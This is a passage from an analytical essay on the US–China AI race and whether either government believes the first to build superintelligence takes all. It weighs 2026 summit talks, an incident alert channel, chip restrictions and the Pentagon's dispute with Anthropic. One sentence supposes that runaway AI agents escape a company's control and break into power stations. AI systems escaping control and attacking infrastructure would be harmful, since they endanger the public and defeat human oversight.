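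That is only weak evidence about Chinese aims. A country that is behind has good reason to recommend sharing and restraint whatever it believes, and a secret programme to build superintelligence would not appear in a party journal. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* also describes China's policy of moving civilian technology quickly into its armed forces. An essay on fairness will do little to reassure an American planner who sees that policy.

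### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September 2026 and agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. They also agreed on a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

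Trump made clear that the AI safety channel he and Xi had agreed to set up was not a slowdown. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, which he put at a year or more (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The following week he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Instead he and the leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would check each company's safeguards.

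Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded different by November. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and warnings of serious incidents. He also said that neither side should have illusions about their differences. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports, and Bessent added that they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions.

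An alert channel is useful even to two countries that each want to win outright. If an American company lost control of a swarm of agents and they broke into Chinese power stations, China might take the accident for an attack unless it was warned. A prompt call lowers the risk of war without changing who is ahead.

It would also require some trust. A country that reports an accident tells its rival roughly what its best systems can do, and that it may have to stop and repair them. If a few months' lead settled everything, this information would be dangerous to share, and each side would be tempted to report late or not at all. The definition of a serious incident and the steps that follow a report therefore matter. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still didn't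 specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The channel would not show whether either side had slowed down. The competition over chips continued. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Beijing objected, but the meeting went ahead.

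### Telling a winner-take-all race from an ordinary one

Most of what governments and companies do in the AI race would make sense with or without a winner-take-all threshold. Companies build data centres because customers pay for AI, and armies want AI because their enemies might get it. An action is good evidence that someone believes in the threshold only if they would be much less likely to take it without that belief.

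Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a government believes the first takes all. The table shows how several actions should change that estimate. The likelihoods are guesses, meant only to illustrate the reasoning.

| Action | Likelihood if it holds the belief | Likelihood if it doesn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up permits for data centres | 95% | 85% | 32% |
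| Restricting a rival's access to chips | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Planning to sell the rival slightly older chips | 15% | 40% | 14% |
| Starting a secret crash programme run by the state | 30% | 2% | 87% |

The United States has done the first two, and Trump has suggested that it could do the third. He told Fox News in November that Chinese buyers might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer designs had overtaken them, as CNA reported in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Selling a rival older chips is a sensible way to make money while staying ahead. It fits less well with the belief that there will be no second place, because a country that is behind can make up for older chips by using more of them.

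US government spending also looks more like ordinary rivalry. Segal reports that Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investors had put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024. The private sum was about 0.4% of US output, close to the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, but it came from people who expect a return. A government that believed in the threshold might let investors pay, but it would probably guard the result closely.

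Its treatment of Anthropic doesn't fit the belief very well either. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using its Claude model in operations against Iran. If officials thought the first superintelligence would decide everything, they took a strange risk by trying to punish one of the two or three companies most likely to build it. They may instead have wanted to establish that the state, not a company, would control such a weapon. That motive is compatible with the belief, but any defence ministry might want similar control over what an important supplier provides.

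The clearest sign that a company expects the first to take all would be that it hoards its discoveries, as Kokotajlo described. American companies do some of this, but they still sell access to systems nearly as good as their best, and Chinese companies often give theirs away. Giving a model away is a good way for a follower to win users from a richer competitor, but it makes little sense for a developer that expects to take over the world with its next version.

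Of all this evidence, Amodei's limit on slowing down comes closest to requiring a belief that the first takes all. In ordinary competition a country can fall a month behind and recover, as car makers and air forces often do. Ruling out any loss of the lead makes sense only if being behind even briefly could be disastrous. But Amodei's worry about careless Chinese laboratories would support much the same limit, and so would Anthropic's commercial interest, so the belief is one of three possible explanations.

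War games can show what people do once they accept the belief. The runners-up who fought the leader in the war game that Katzke and Futerman cite acted much as one would expect of players who thought losing was unbearable. But a war game's designers decide what the winning technology can do, and its players don't have to live in the cities they put at risk. The players' choices are therefore better evidence of what the belief leads people to do than of how many officials hold it.

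Real governments have not gone nearly that far. No country has attacked a rival's data centres over superintelligence, and neither the United States nor China has announced a state-run project to build it. Governments might act differently if they thought the threshold was months rather than years away, and one that had already started a crash programme would have good reason to hide it.
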